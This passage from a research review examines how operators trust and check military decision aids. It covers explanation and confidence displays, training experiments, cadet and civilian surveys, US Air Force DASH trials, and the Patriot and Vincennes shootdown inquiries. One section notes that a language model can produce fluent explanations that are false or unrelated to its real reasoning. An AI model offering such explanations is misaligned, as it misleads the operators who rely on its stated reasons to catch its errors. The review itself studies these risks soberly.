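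That effort probably explains some of the other exceptions too. Daly's participants could accept every recommendation with one menu command, so doing that was the quickest way to cope. The strike planners had to remember that the automated function existed, call on it and evaluate its plan, and some of them froze instead. A heavy workload should push operators towards whatever takes the least thought, whether or not that means using the aid.

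## Do explanations, confidence displays and training correct misplaced trust?

Operators under pressure often follow an aid without judging its advice. Designers have tried to prevent this by adding explanations and confidence displays to aids, and trainers by giving operators practice. Explanations and practice have helped in experiments, but the evidence for confidence displays is much weaker. In several experiments, operators rejected more wrong advice when they could see the reasons for it. In another, aircrew made about half as many mistakes after 45 minutes of practice at checking software's proposals.

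A remedy for misplaced trust should make operators accept more correct advice and reject more wrong advice, not just trust the aid more. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations and 80 are correct. A more attractive display raises acceptance of the correct ones from 80 to 90 percent, and of the wrong ones from 40 to 60 percent. Operators then accept eight more correct recommendations and four more wrong ones. Trust ratings would probably rise, and so would the number of correct decisions, but the operators would be no better at telling good advice from bad. If accepting a wrong strike recommendation is more than twice as bad as rejecting a correct one, the new display does more harm than good.

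### Reasons for a convoy's new route

An aid's "transparency" is how much it shows of its reasoning, confidence and limits. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two US Army Research Laboratory experiments on transparency, each with 60 participants whose average age was about 21. Participants supervised a convoy of one manned and two unmanned vehicles in a simulated city, looked for threats in the vehicles' camera feeds and answered questions from their command.

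Software called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes over three half-hour missions. Twelve were right and six were wrong. Messages from command indicated whether a danger on the original route was real or had passed, so a careful participant could catch the errors.

One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended changing the convoy's route. Another also saw the reason, such as dense fog. A third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. In the first experiment, the map showed dangers on the current route but nothing about the alternative. In the second, it showed dangers on both routes. The percentages below come from the average number of errors in each group of 20.

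| Dangers on the map | RoboLeader's message | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route | Recommendation only | 93% | 46% | 58.6 |
| Current route | With reason | 91% | 81% | 54.4 |
| Current route | With reason and report's age | 94% | 56% | 61.6 |
| Both routes | Recommendation only | 69% | 83% | 51.0 |
| Both routes | With reason | 68% | 85% | 51.8 |
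| Both routes | With reason and report's age | 74% | 75% | 52.0 |

With little route information, people who saw only the recommendations rejected fewer than half of the wrong ones, and six of the 20 accepted them all. Those who also saw the reasons rejected 81 percent of the wrong recommendations (p = .001) and still accepted nearly all of the correct ones. They were therefore better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, not just more suspicious. Applying the sensitivity formula from signal detection theory to these averages gives a rough d′ of 1.4 without the reasons and 2.2 with them.

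RoboLeader's reason added few facts, because map icons already showed everyone the dangers. It may have helped by putting RoboLeader's claim into words directly above the window with messages from command, where people could easily compare the two.

Adding the report's age undid much of the improvement. People rejected 56 percent of the wrong advice, significantly less than with the reason alone (p = .016), and trusted RoboLeader more (p = .029). Trust was lowest in the group that decided best, so a designer who chose the most trusted of the three messages would have rejected the one that led to the best decisions.

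Wright and colleagues suggest that showing the report's age made the message ambiguous and began to overwhelm people. The ambiguity is plausible, since a four-hour-old report of fog leaves open whether the fog has cleared. But the workload ratings don't fit the idea that people were overwhelmed, because those who saw the report's age tended to report less time pressure and less frustration than those who saw only the reason. Perhaps an exact time made the report seem more reliable.

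The researchers treat accepting wrong advice as complacency, which may be too harsh. In the first experiment, they had told participants that RoboLeader's route was at least as safe as the original, so participants had no reason to think a needless detour would endanger the convoy. Some may have accepted it out of caution. But all three groups received the same instruction, so it can't explain why the group given the reason accepted so few needless detours.

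### When operators could see both routes

In the second experiment, some messages explained RoboLeader's recommendation by listing the dangers on each route and how heavily it had weighed them. Neither these reasons nor the age of the reports significantly changed how much wrong advice people accepted. Even people who saw only the recommendation rejected 83 percent of the wrong advice.

But they also rejected almost a third of the correct advice, compared with 7 percent in the first experiment. Their d′ was about 1.5, close to the 1.4 of people who had the same message but less information on the map. The fuller map seems to have made people more willing to reject advice without making them much better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Each group in the second experiment averaged between 13.2 and 13.4 correct decisions out of 18, while someone who accepted all the advice would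 have made 12.

People probably found it harder to compare dangers on two routes than to check whether one danger had passed, since those who saw only the recommendation took 10.9 seconds per decision in the second experiment and 7.6 in the first. They may also have been reluctant to accept a proposed route with a danger on it, even when the original route was worse. The two experiments used different people, so comparisons between them are less reliable than comparisons between groups within each experiment.

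Longer messages may also have led people to find fewer threats in the camera feeds. In the second experiment, people who saw the reports' age found an average of 40, while those who saw the reasons alone found 48 (p = .052).

The reasons may have helped some people more than others. Before the task, participants filled in a questionnaire meant to measure how prone they were to complacency about automation. Among those who saw reasons, people with low scores rejected more wrong advice than people with high scores. Among those who saw only the recommendation, the two groups did about equally well. However, this difference in the effect of the reasons was not statistically significant. Oddly for a measure of complacency, people with high scores also rejected more correct advice and gave RoboLeader lower ratings for trust and usability.

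In both experiments, the simulation paused from when a participant acknowledged a recommendation until they accepted or rejected it, so they could read the reason without time pressure. A battle manager with aircraft closing on a target has no such pause, and may act on the recommendation without reading the reason. An experiment that kept the convoy moving would show how much of the benefit remains under time pressure.

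### Reasons and doubts about a plan

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, covers five early studies of transparency. The strongest result in favour of showing uncertainty comes from a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in which participants directed several unmanned vehicles on missions for a commander. For each mission, software recommended Plan A, and participants could accept it or choose Plan B.

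The simplest display showed only the plans. A fuller one added the software's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and how well they would cover the area. The fullest also showed the software's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and the gains in percentage points, so the rates for the simplest can be calculated.

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
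|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing the reasons significantly increased how often participants accepted correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice, so they weren't simply becoming more trusting or more suspicious. Adding the uncertainty led them to reject significantly more wrong advice but made no significant difference to how they treated correct advice. Decision times and workload ratings didn't differ between the displays.

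Participants trusted the software's decisions more with the fullest display than with the plans alone, while the display with only reasons did not differ significantly from either. Decisions were therefore best when trust was highest in this experiment, but when trust was lowest in the first convoy experiment. This is a good reason not to choose a display by its trust ratings.

A note about uncertainty helped in one experiment and a report's age did harm in the other, perhaps because the note was easier to use. The note about fog pointed to a particular weakness in Plan A, which was a reason to consider Plan B if the mission depended on speed. Participants who saw a report's age had to work out for themselves whether an hour or four hours mattered. If this explanation is right, designers should show operators the uncertainty that bears on their choice and leave out details that need further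 interpretation. The explanation is a guess, however, because the two experiments differed in many other ways.

The other early results are mixed. In a 2015 route-planning experiment, people guiding a team of soldiers and a robot used less fuel when they saw reasons than when they saw only basic information. They used more fuel again when researchers added a forecast of how each route would affect the team's resources. In a 2016 study by Selkowitz and colleagues, people trusted a robotic squad member more when its display included predicted outcomes, but the increase was no longer significant when the display also showed uncertainty.

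Later work is more encouraging about giving operators the reasons for an aid's advice. The 2023 article *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency usually makes people more accurate in accepting and rejecting advice, though some studies found no benefit and others found that people agreed with the aid too readily. In Loft and colleagues' experiment on risk, for example, people with the more transparent aid checked it less, and their decisions were no better.

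### True reasons and false ones

In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so operators could use the aid's stated reasons to catch its mistakes. For example, if the aid recommended a vehicle for its speed when the mission mainly needed a good camera, the operator could spot the error from the stated reason.

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write a fluent explanation that is false or unrelated to how it reached its answer. Such an explanation could make a wrong recommendation harder to reject. None of these experiments used a language model, so their results may not apply to a planning staff that does.

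A useful test would give staff the same wrong courses of action with a true reason, a false reason or no reason, and count how many they rejected. Staff should be able to disprove some of the false reasons from information on the screen, but not others. If they rejected fewer wrong courses of action with false reasons than with none, explanations from an unreliable model would be worse than no explanations. The test would also need good courses of action, because staff who had seen a few false reasons might start rejecting everything.

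### Context instead of confidence

An aid can also show the conditions that affect its reliability and let the operator judge what they mean. Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*. Seventeen participants had to reassign surveillance aircraft quickly as needs changed. They worked by hand, with an aid that recommended a plan, or with a similar aid that also showed the factors affecting its reliability. The aids' recommendations were correct 80 percent of the time.

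When the aid was right, participants covered more of what they had to observe than they did by hand. When it was wrong, their performance suffered, but less so with the contextual information. This behavioural evidence is more relevant than a trust rating. But the experiment measured coverage and replanning time, so it is unclear what share of wrong recommendations participants rejected. They might have rejected bad plans outright, or accepted them and then repaired the worst parts. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because there were only 17 participants.

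A confidence display is simpler, attaching a figure to each piece of advice, such as 95 percent for one vehicle and 65 percent for another. In Wang, Jamieson and Hollands's experiment, telling people how often a rifle-mounted aid failed to recognise friends improved their reliance on it. A separate figure for each answer should also help an operator decide which answers to check, which a single figure for the whole aid doesn't do.

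*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) varied how much of its reasoning a decision aid showed and whether it showed its confidence in its advice. Participants chose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission and agreed or disagreed with the aid's advice. They used the aid more accurately when it showed more of its reasoning, but showing its confidence did not improve their accuracy.

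A confidence figure can fail to help even when it is accurate. Suppose an aid is 95 percent sure of half its answers and 65 percent sure of the rest, and that it is right exactly that often, so its overall reliability is 80 percent. An operator who is right 75 percent of the time on any case should follow the confident answers and work out the others alone. That gives

0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 75 = 85 percent

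which is five points better than following the aid on everything. But operators often struggle with the same cases as the aid. If this operator is right on 90 percent of the cases where the aid is confident and 60 percent of those where it isn't, the aid is better on both. The operator should then always follow it, whatever the figure, and the display can't improve the decision. It could only make things worse, by tempting the operator to overrule the aid on hard cases.

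This may or may not be what happened to Tatasciore and colleagues' participants. But it suggests that a confidence display is worth having only if the operator has another source of information on the doubtful cases, such as a second drone or a call to the unit nearest the target, and enough time to use it.

### Uncertainty on a tactical map

Soldiers may see the output of target-recognition software as symbols on a map, where a doubtful identification can look just like a certain one. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) proposes a way to test remedies for this problem. The researchers generated a battle with an Army simulation and displayed it on the Tactical Awareness Kit, a map application. At some decision points, they paused the battle and tested how well users understood the situation.

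Researchers compared two ways of showing the probability of each target's identity. One printed it in a label beside the target's symbol. The other showed a dot that users had to hover over to see the probability. Users understood the situation best with the labels, which the researchers thought was because they could read them without hovering.

The paper reports a result, but its main contribution is the method. The researchers acknowledge that they had few users and only two designs. Their result concerns awareness of the situation, but a soldier can read that a vehicle is 60 percent likely to be hostile and still treat it as certainly hostile once the order to fire arrives. The next experiment with this set-up should count how many correct and wrong identifications users accept with labels, with dots and with no probabilities.

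### Teaching operators when an aid is likely to fail

Training can give operators the same knowledge before the mission, when they have time to absorb it. Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman described a model for such training in 1998. In their model, trust is the operator's judgement of how likely the aid is to be right in the present situation. Operators misplace trust when they fail to recognise the conditions in which the aid does well or badly, so training should teach those conditions instead of simply raising or lowering trust.

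In a hypothetical case, an aid correctly identifies 95 percent of vehicles on roads but only 35 percent in woods. Three quarters of the vehicles are on roads, so the aid's overall reliability is 80 percent. An operator working alone is right 75 percent of the time in both places.

| How the operator uses the aid | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Follows it everywhere | 80% |
| Knows that it errs on one vehicle in five, and does a random fifth by hand | 79% |
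| Follows it on roads and works alone in woods | 90% |

The general warning is accurate but doesn't help the operator find the errors. The specific lesson adds ten points without changing the operator's opinion of the aid's overall reliability.

The idea is sensible, but the model alone is not evidence that the training works. Such training also depends on someone knowing where the aid fails. Developers who tested a classifier in woods may know that it performs poorly there, but not that it fails on vehicles under a new kind of netting. Instructors would have to keep updating their lessons as the enemy adapts.

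### Aircrew who practised checking

Operators can also learn to check an aid's proposals faster and more accurately without learning when it tends to fail. Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, tested this at the French air force's academy. Their 40 participants, military aircrew with an average age of about 24, flew a low-altitude route in virtual reality for 15 minutes, in a cockpit with a real stick and throttle.

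Every 90 seconds, the cockpit display showed a target and a reference object, with a statement about their relative positions. The statements simulated proposals from drones that would fly alongside a future fighter. Participants had ten seconds to judge whether each statement was correct, and half of the statements were wrong.

After the first flight, 18 participants practised the task on an ordinary computer for about 45 minutes. They judged 160 statements, and after each one they saw the right answer and a compass that helped explain it. The other 22 did not practise. Everyone flew again 24 hours later.

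| | Errors before | Errors after | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With practice | 48% | 25% | 7.5 s | 6.0 s |
| Without practice | 51% | 43% | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |

Errors fell significantly more in the group that practised (p = .009), and so did response times. Workload ratings fell by similar amounts in both groups.

Hurault and colleagues didn't separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections, but the design makes it possible to recover part of the answer. Half of the statements were right and half were wrong, so

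share of right statements accepted − share of wrong statements accepted = 1 − 2 × error rate

This difference rose from 4 percentage points before practice, when the aircrew were close to guessing, to 50 afterwards. In the group without practice, it rose from −2 to 14. If participants had only become more trusting or more suspicious, the difference would have stayed near zero, because accepting everything and rejecting everything both give an error rate of 50 percent. The practice must therefore have improved the aircrew's judgement, though it isn't clear whether they mostly accepted more right statements or rejected more wrong ones.

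This is good evidence that short practice improves checking, but weak evidence about its effect on trust. The researchers didn't measure trust, and the software had no pattern of failures for participants to learn. The group without practice also did nothing in its place, so the experiment can't show whether this training is better than another 45 minutes in the simulator.

The software's error rate is the biggest obstacle to applying the result. Half of its proposals were wrong, and operators tend to check a more reliable aid less. Aircrew who had learned to check well might still stop checking a drone that was wrong one time in twenty.

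## Do the findings hold for soldiers and real command posts?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or other civilians, and none faced a real enemy. In the few direct comparisons with civilians, military participants either followed wrong AI advice less often or were more willing to act on their own judgment. Military exercises with working AI software have produced figures on its speed and quality but almost nothing on trust. Official inquiries describe two real disasters. In one, a crew had learned to trust its system, and in the other, a crew misread accurate data, though much else went wrong in both.

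### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the closest comparison of future officers with civilians. In a May 2025 survey, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Civilians had done the same task in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024). The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 civilians who had attended university and were no older than 25.

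After five practice rounds with feedback, everyone did ten rounds of seven or ten seconds each, often with part of the aircraft hidden. In each round they answered, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. In fact, the advice was right or wrong at random, so it was right about half the time under every description.

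The main results cover the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, share of all trials analysed | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
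| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of trials with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians (p < .001). The adjusted rates are about twice the raw ones because they count only the trials with wrong advice. If half of the cadets' 516 trials had wrong advice, their 20 switches to follow it give a rate of 7.8 percent, and the same calculation for civilians gives 18.0 percent. The adjusted rates differ slightly from these figures because the statistical model also accounts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

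Kahn and colleagues call the 44 and 45 percent figures algorithm aversion, but that label is probably wrong for most of these trials. They describe the analysis as covering advice that contradicted the first answer. However, the 516 trials seem to be all the easy rounds with AI advice, since 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and an AI adviser in four rounds out of nine, should produce about 524. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. So the figures can't show that cadets are as averse to AI as civilians, or that aversion is more common than automation bias in either group.

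The counts allow a rough estimate of how many changes of mind helped. If half of the advice was correct, cadets switched to a right answer about 29 times and to a wrong one 20 times. Civilians switched to a right answer about 78 times and to a wrong one 143 times. The advice would then have raised the cadets' accuracy slightly and lowered the civilians' by about four percentage points.

The cadets may have done better because they were better at the task. Civilians got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

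Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in decision-making and AI may explain the difference. In the full 2022 sample, Horowitz and Kahn had found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. About 14 percent of the cadets answered both quiz questions on AI correctly, compared with 0.28 percent of the original 9,000. But knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for which group a person belonged to. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets may have been more careful before they arrived.

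The two groups' attitudes differed less than their behaviour. Cadets followed the AI less often than civilians, but their average trust score was slightly higher, at 0.61 compared with 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the weak link between stated trust and use in other experiments. Cadets were less trusting on one item, which asked whether AI is more accurate than humans. More cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 percentage points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points.

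Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to whether the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Civilians switched about equally often (11.7 and 11.4 percent). The description was unrelated to the quality of the advice in this survey, but in a command post it would usually be worth heeding.

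This is weak evidence that officers in general are well calibrated. The surveys were three years apart, and people's willingness to take advice from an AI may have changed in that time, even though the aircraft were the same. The civilians came from nine countries, while the cadets came from one academy, and 72 percent of the cadets surveyed were men. The advice was also right only half the time, so ignoring it was often the better choice. The same reluctance to switch could be harmful with an aid that is right 95 percent of the time.

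People could change their answers only after receiving advice, so the survey also couldn't detect errors of omission, in which an operator misses something because the aid raised no alarm. The seven-second limit puts some pressure on people, but nothing like combat stress.

### Serving soldiers and officers

Cadets have little military experience, but *Leading the Convoy* gave the convoy task to 29 experienced special operations members, who were 38 years old on average, and compared them with 126 students, who were 19 on average. A significantly larger share of the soldiers took the route that neither the officer nor the map had recommended (p = .011). A somewhat larger share of the students followed the map, but that difference could easily be chance (p = .11). The two groups followed the officer about equally often.

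The soldiers also reported a lower workload than the students, averaging 32 compared with 46, which may have left them more attention for working out their own routes. Age could matter as much as military experience, though, and the task had no correct answer for judging whether the soldiers' independence led to better routes. Still, a designer who had tested the map only on students would have been wrong to assume that soldiers would choose one of the two recommendations.

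For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger study, researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or resistance to AI, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion.

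Officers can reasonably reject more recommendations when civilians are likely to die, because a more serious mistake calls for stronger evidence, as in combat identification. They are biased if they reject a recommendation from software that they would accept from an equally reliable analyst. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and officers' preference for the analysts shrank when they saw more of the data behind the recommendation.

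This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the one from West Point. The cadets labelled aircraft, while the Israelis judged strikes that could kill civilians, and caution in the second task can look like distrust of the aid. Neither result shows how serving personnel respond when the aid is wrong, because the cadets had no command experience and the published summary of the Israeli experiments doesn't separate right recommendations from wrong ones. If explanations made officers accept more of both, the added errors would offset some of the benefit.

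Senior officers have mostly answered questions about trust instead of using an aid. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers judged descriptions of AI systems whose features varied at random, a conjoint design that let the researcher estimate how much each feature mattered. The systems were for strategic decisions, such as those in a crisis that might lead to war.

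In a commentary for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko describes varying nine attributes of battlefield AI to see how they affected officers' trust. Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was not lethal, when it was precise, when humans kept some control, and when it was under international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission.

Lushenko argues that the results contradict the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results do show that officers trust some systems more than others. But the experiment gave officers no advice to accept, check or reject, so it measured their standards for trusting AI without testing whether they would apply them. An officer who says that a precise system under human control deserves more trust could still approve its recommendations too quickly during a night shift.

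Soldiers might instead pay little attention to decision aids. In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra ran simulated battlefield experiments on "vision AI", software that detects, tracks and labels items on a screen. The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes participants choosing whether to shoot. In a later article for the Centre, researchers question the assumption, shared by optimists and pessimists about these tools, that personnel will take the tools' output into account at all. If personnel ignore an aid, it can't cause automation bias or prevent mistakes.

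### The US Air Force's trials with working software

The US Air Force's DASH experiments come closer to a real command post than any survey. Battle managers work through simulated problems as a crew, under time pressure, with software that companies build or adapt during the event. Because the software's errors are not scripted, these trials could help show whether findings from scripted aids hold for real software.

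In DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, the software had to choose a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. A general involved in the trials told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the software's plans were usable. For example, it might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud that would block the sensor.

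Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more upbeat. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" after two weeks of development. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that to over 90 percent. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

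That is about 300 solutions per problem. A battle manager would need 50 minutes to look at each for ten seconds, so someone or something has to shorten the list first. If the software does it, an aid meant to widen the commander's choice ends up ranking a few options. The experiments on decision automation suggest that operators will then find it hard to notice when the ranking is wrong.

DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The task was to produce whole courses of action, such as a plan for an airstrike or for moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley reports the main results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

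| | Human teams | AI software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| Share viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% (best tool) |

The Air Force designed the trial, judged the plans and published these figures. The 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure is for human performance in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, told Breaking Defense in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents to read beforehand. The developer of the best tool, he said, had converted all of that material into a form the software could use. He also said that none of the tools was ready for operations,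 and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

The DASH simulations couldn't fully include weather, which is another reason for caution. Henley explains that staff introduced some of its effects by hand, such as closed airfields. Cloud had made a DASH 2 plan unusable. The organisers saw no "hallucinations", or invented output, in DASH 3, but that doesn't show how the software would handle weather effects that the simulation left out.

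The software's advantage was large enough that these caveats are unlikely to explain all of it, and AI models have improved a good deal since. The trial can't show how well people decide with the software's help, because the published figures only compare people working alone to software working alone.

If the best tool really is right 97 percent of the time, human review could even make its plans worse. Suppose reviewers catch half of the invalid plans but also reject 5 percent of the valid ones, and replace whatever they reject with plans of their own, 48 percent of which are valid. The share of valid plans is then

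0.97 × 0.95 + (0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.50) × 0.48 = 0.952

This is almost two points lower than if they had approved everything. The review would still be worthwhile if the invalid plans operators caught were the ones that would have killed friendly troops, or if the tool did worse outside the exercise. To know whether the review helps, the Air Force would have to count how often operators reject valid plans and how often they reject invalid ones.

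It doesn't appear to have published such a count, or a measurement of trust, for any of these trials. In DASH 2, researchers collected data on performance, workload and "teaming dynamics". Henley's article on DASH 3 says trust "steadily increased" but supports this only with participants' comments. One lieutenant was initially sceptical but came to trust the software because some of its plans were "about 80% solutions" that made a good starting point. That sounds like a sensible way to use an imperfect aid, but the evidence is one person's account in a press release.

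An experiment in May 2026 joined three kinds of tool into one workflow: one identified possible targets and other objects, one matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and one produced courses of action. A captain quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and could do five or six in that time with the software. The Air Force was still analysing the data when that article appeared. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which appears to describe the same event, quotes a researcher who says a well-designed team of humans and machines can free up operators' mental resources, but it gives no figures for accuracy or trust.

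Linking tools makes trust harder to calibrate. If each of three tools were right 95 percent of the time and their errors were independent, the chain would be right only 86 percent of the time. A battle manager may see a sound plan for striking the wrong vehicle because a tool made a mistake two steps earlier. Someone who had learned to trust each tool separately would probably trust the final plan too much.

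The War Zone also describes an earlier test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot turned off an AI assistant before it could help, convinced that it would put the pilot in danger. This would count as clear disuse in a log of behaviour, but whether it was a mistake depends on whether the pilot was right about the danger.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best evidence on how operators rely on decision aids in real operations comes from inquiries into disasters. These inquiries are biased toward failures, because cases where an operator rightly trusted an aid are not investigated. But investigators can examine recordings, wreckage and training in more detail than a questionnaire allows.

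During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the Tornado shootdown. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, and the aircraft did not reply to an electronic query. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and chose to do so.

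The British board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats and gave too little attention to threats specific to Iraq or to recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of the training. It concluded that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators "were trained to trust the system's software". It considered this appropriate for a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

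People often cite these shootdowns as examples of overreliance on automation. The description fits, although neither summary uses the word, and the reliance was something the Army had taught. The board's list of other contributing factors is long:

- The Tornado's identification system had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about.
- The battery lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
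- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, so they were very broad.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

The last of these made the aid's error especially hard to catch. In an experiment, a careful participant can usually find the right answer somewhere on the screen. This crew had little to check the symbol against, so telling them to trust it less would not have helped them identify the object. They could have waited, but that might have killed them if the symbol had been right.

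According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley and colleagues describe losing skills and losing track of the situation as the two main problems when automation turns operators into supervisors. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't reproduce 12 years of such training.

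An overall reliability figure is also a poor guide to rare events. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, against about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to roughly one in 20,000 flights. But they make up 18 percent of the 11 engagements (nine missiles and two mistakes), and this is the rate that matters to the crew. It matches the rate that the Army Research Laboratory reports.

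### The USS Vincennes

In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of harmful algorithm aversion. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew rejected the output.

The official investigation doesn't support that version. In an endorsement printed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the system's sensor data were accurate, but that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew had to make that judgement themselves, so they had no correct identification from the system to reject.

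The crew themselves misidentified the airliner. One member picked up a signal of a kind that Iranian F-14 fighters used and announced that the contact was an F-14. The signal may have come from another aircraft. The equipment had been set to query the area around the airport, and it didn't automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. After the announcement, only one officer raised the possibility that the contact was a commercial flight.

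A crew member then reported that the airliner was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, when it was actually climbing. Three others on watch supported the report, though perhaps only because they had heard it from someone else. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the crew also believed that the airliner was flying at a fighter's speed. The captain, who had less than five minutes to decide, fired when the airliner was nine miles away.

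If the crew had relied more on the altitude data, they would have known that the aircraft was climbing. In that sense this was disuse of good information, though nobody seems to have decided to distrust the system. The crew were in a gunfight with Iranian boats and had been warned of a possible attack that weekend, so they probably saw what they expected to see. The chairman doubted that the altitude error was decisive, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. His account also defends the captain and mainly blames Iran, so it is not a neutral judgement of how much the error mattered.

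The case complicates the advice to automate information rather than decisions. Aegis displayed data and left the judgement to the crew, as many researchers recommend, and the crew misread the data under stress. The chairman suggested studying a display that showed whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. This would still be information automation, but the crew would not have to work out the trend from changing numbers while their ship was turning hard at 30 knots.

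### AI in recent campaigns

Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report, write that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 US campaign against Iran, and that information that had once taken hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes. A 2026 Carnegie Endowment essay also notes reports that decision-support systems were central to US and Israeli operations there. These accounts show that the forces used AI on a large scale and worked faster with it. They don't include the share of recommendations that operators checked or rejected, which is needed to judge how much operators relied on the systems.

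The pace of the strikes is not a substitute for that figure. At about 340 targets a day, checking each for ten minutes would take 57 hours, which seven or eight people could do in a normal shift. The campaign could have had that much checking or hardly any, depending on how many people had the job, what they could see and whether they were expected to object.

Staffing may be the greater worry. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 about 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 were presumably doing work that software does better, but some would have noticed things that looked wrong, and a team of 20 has fewer chances to notice them.

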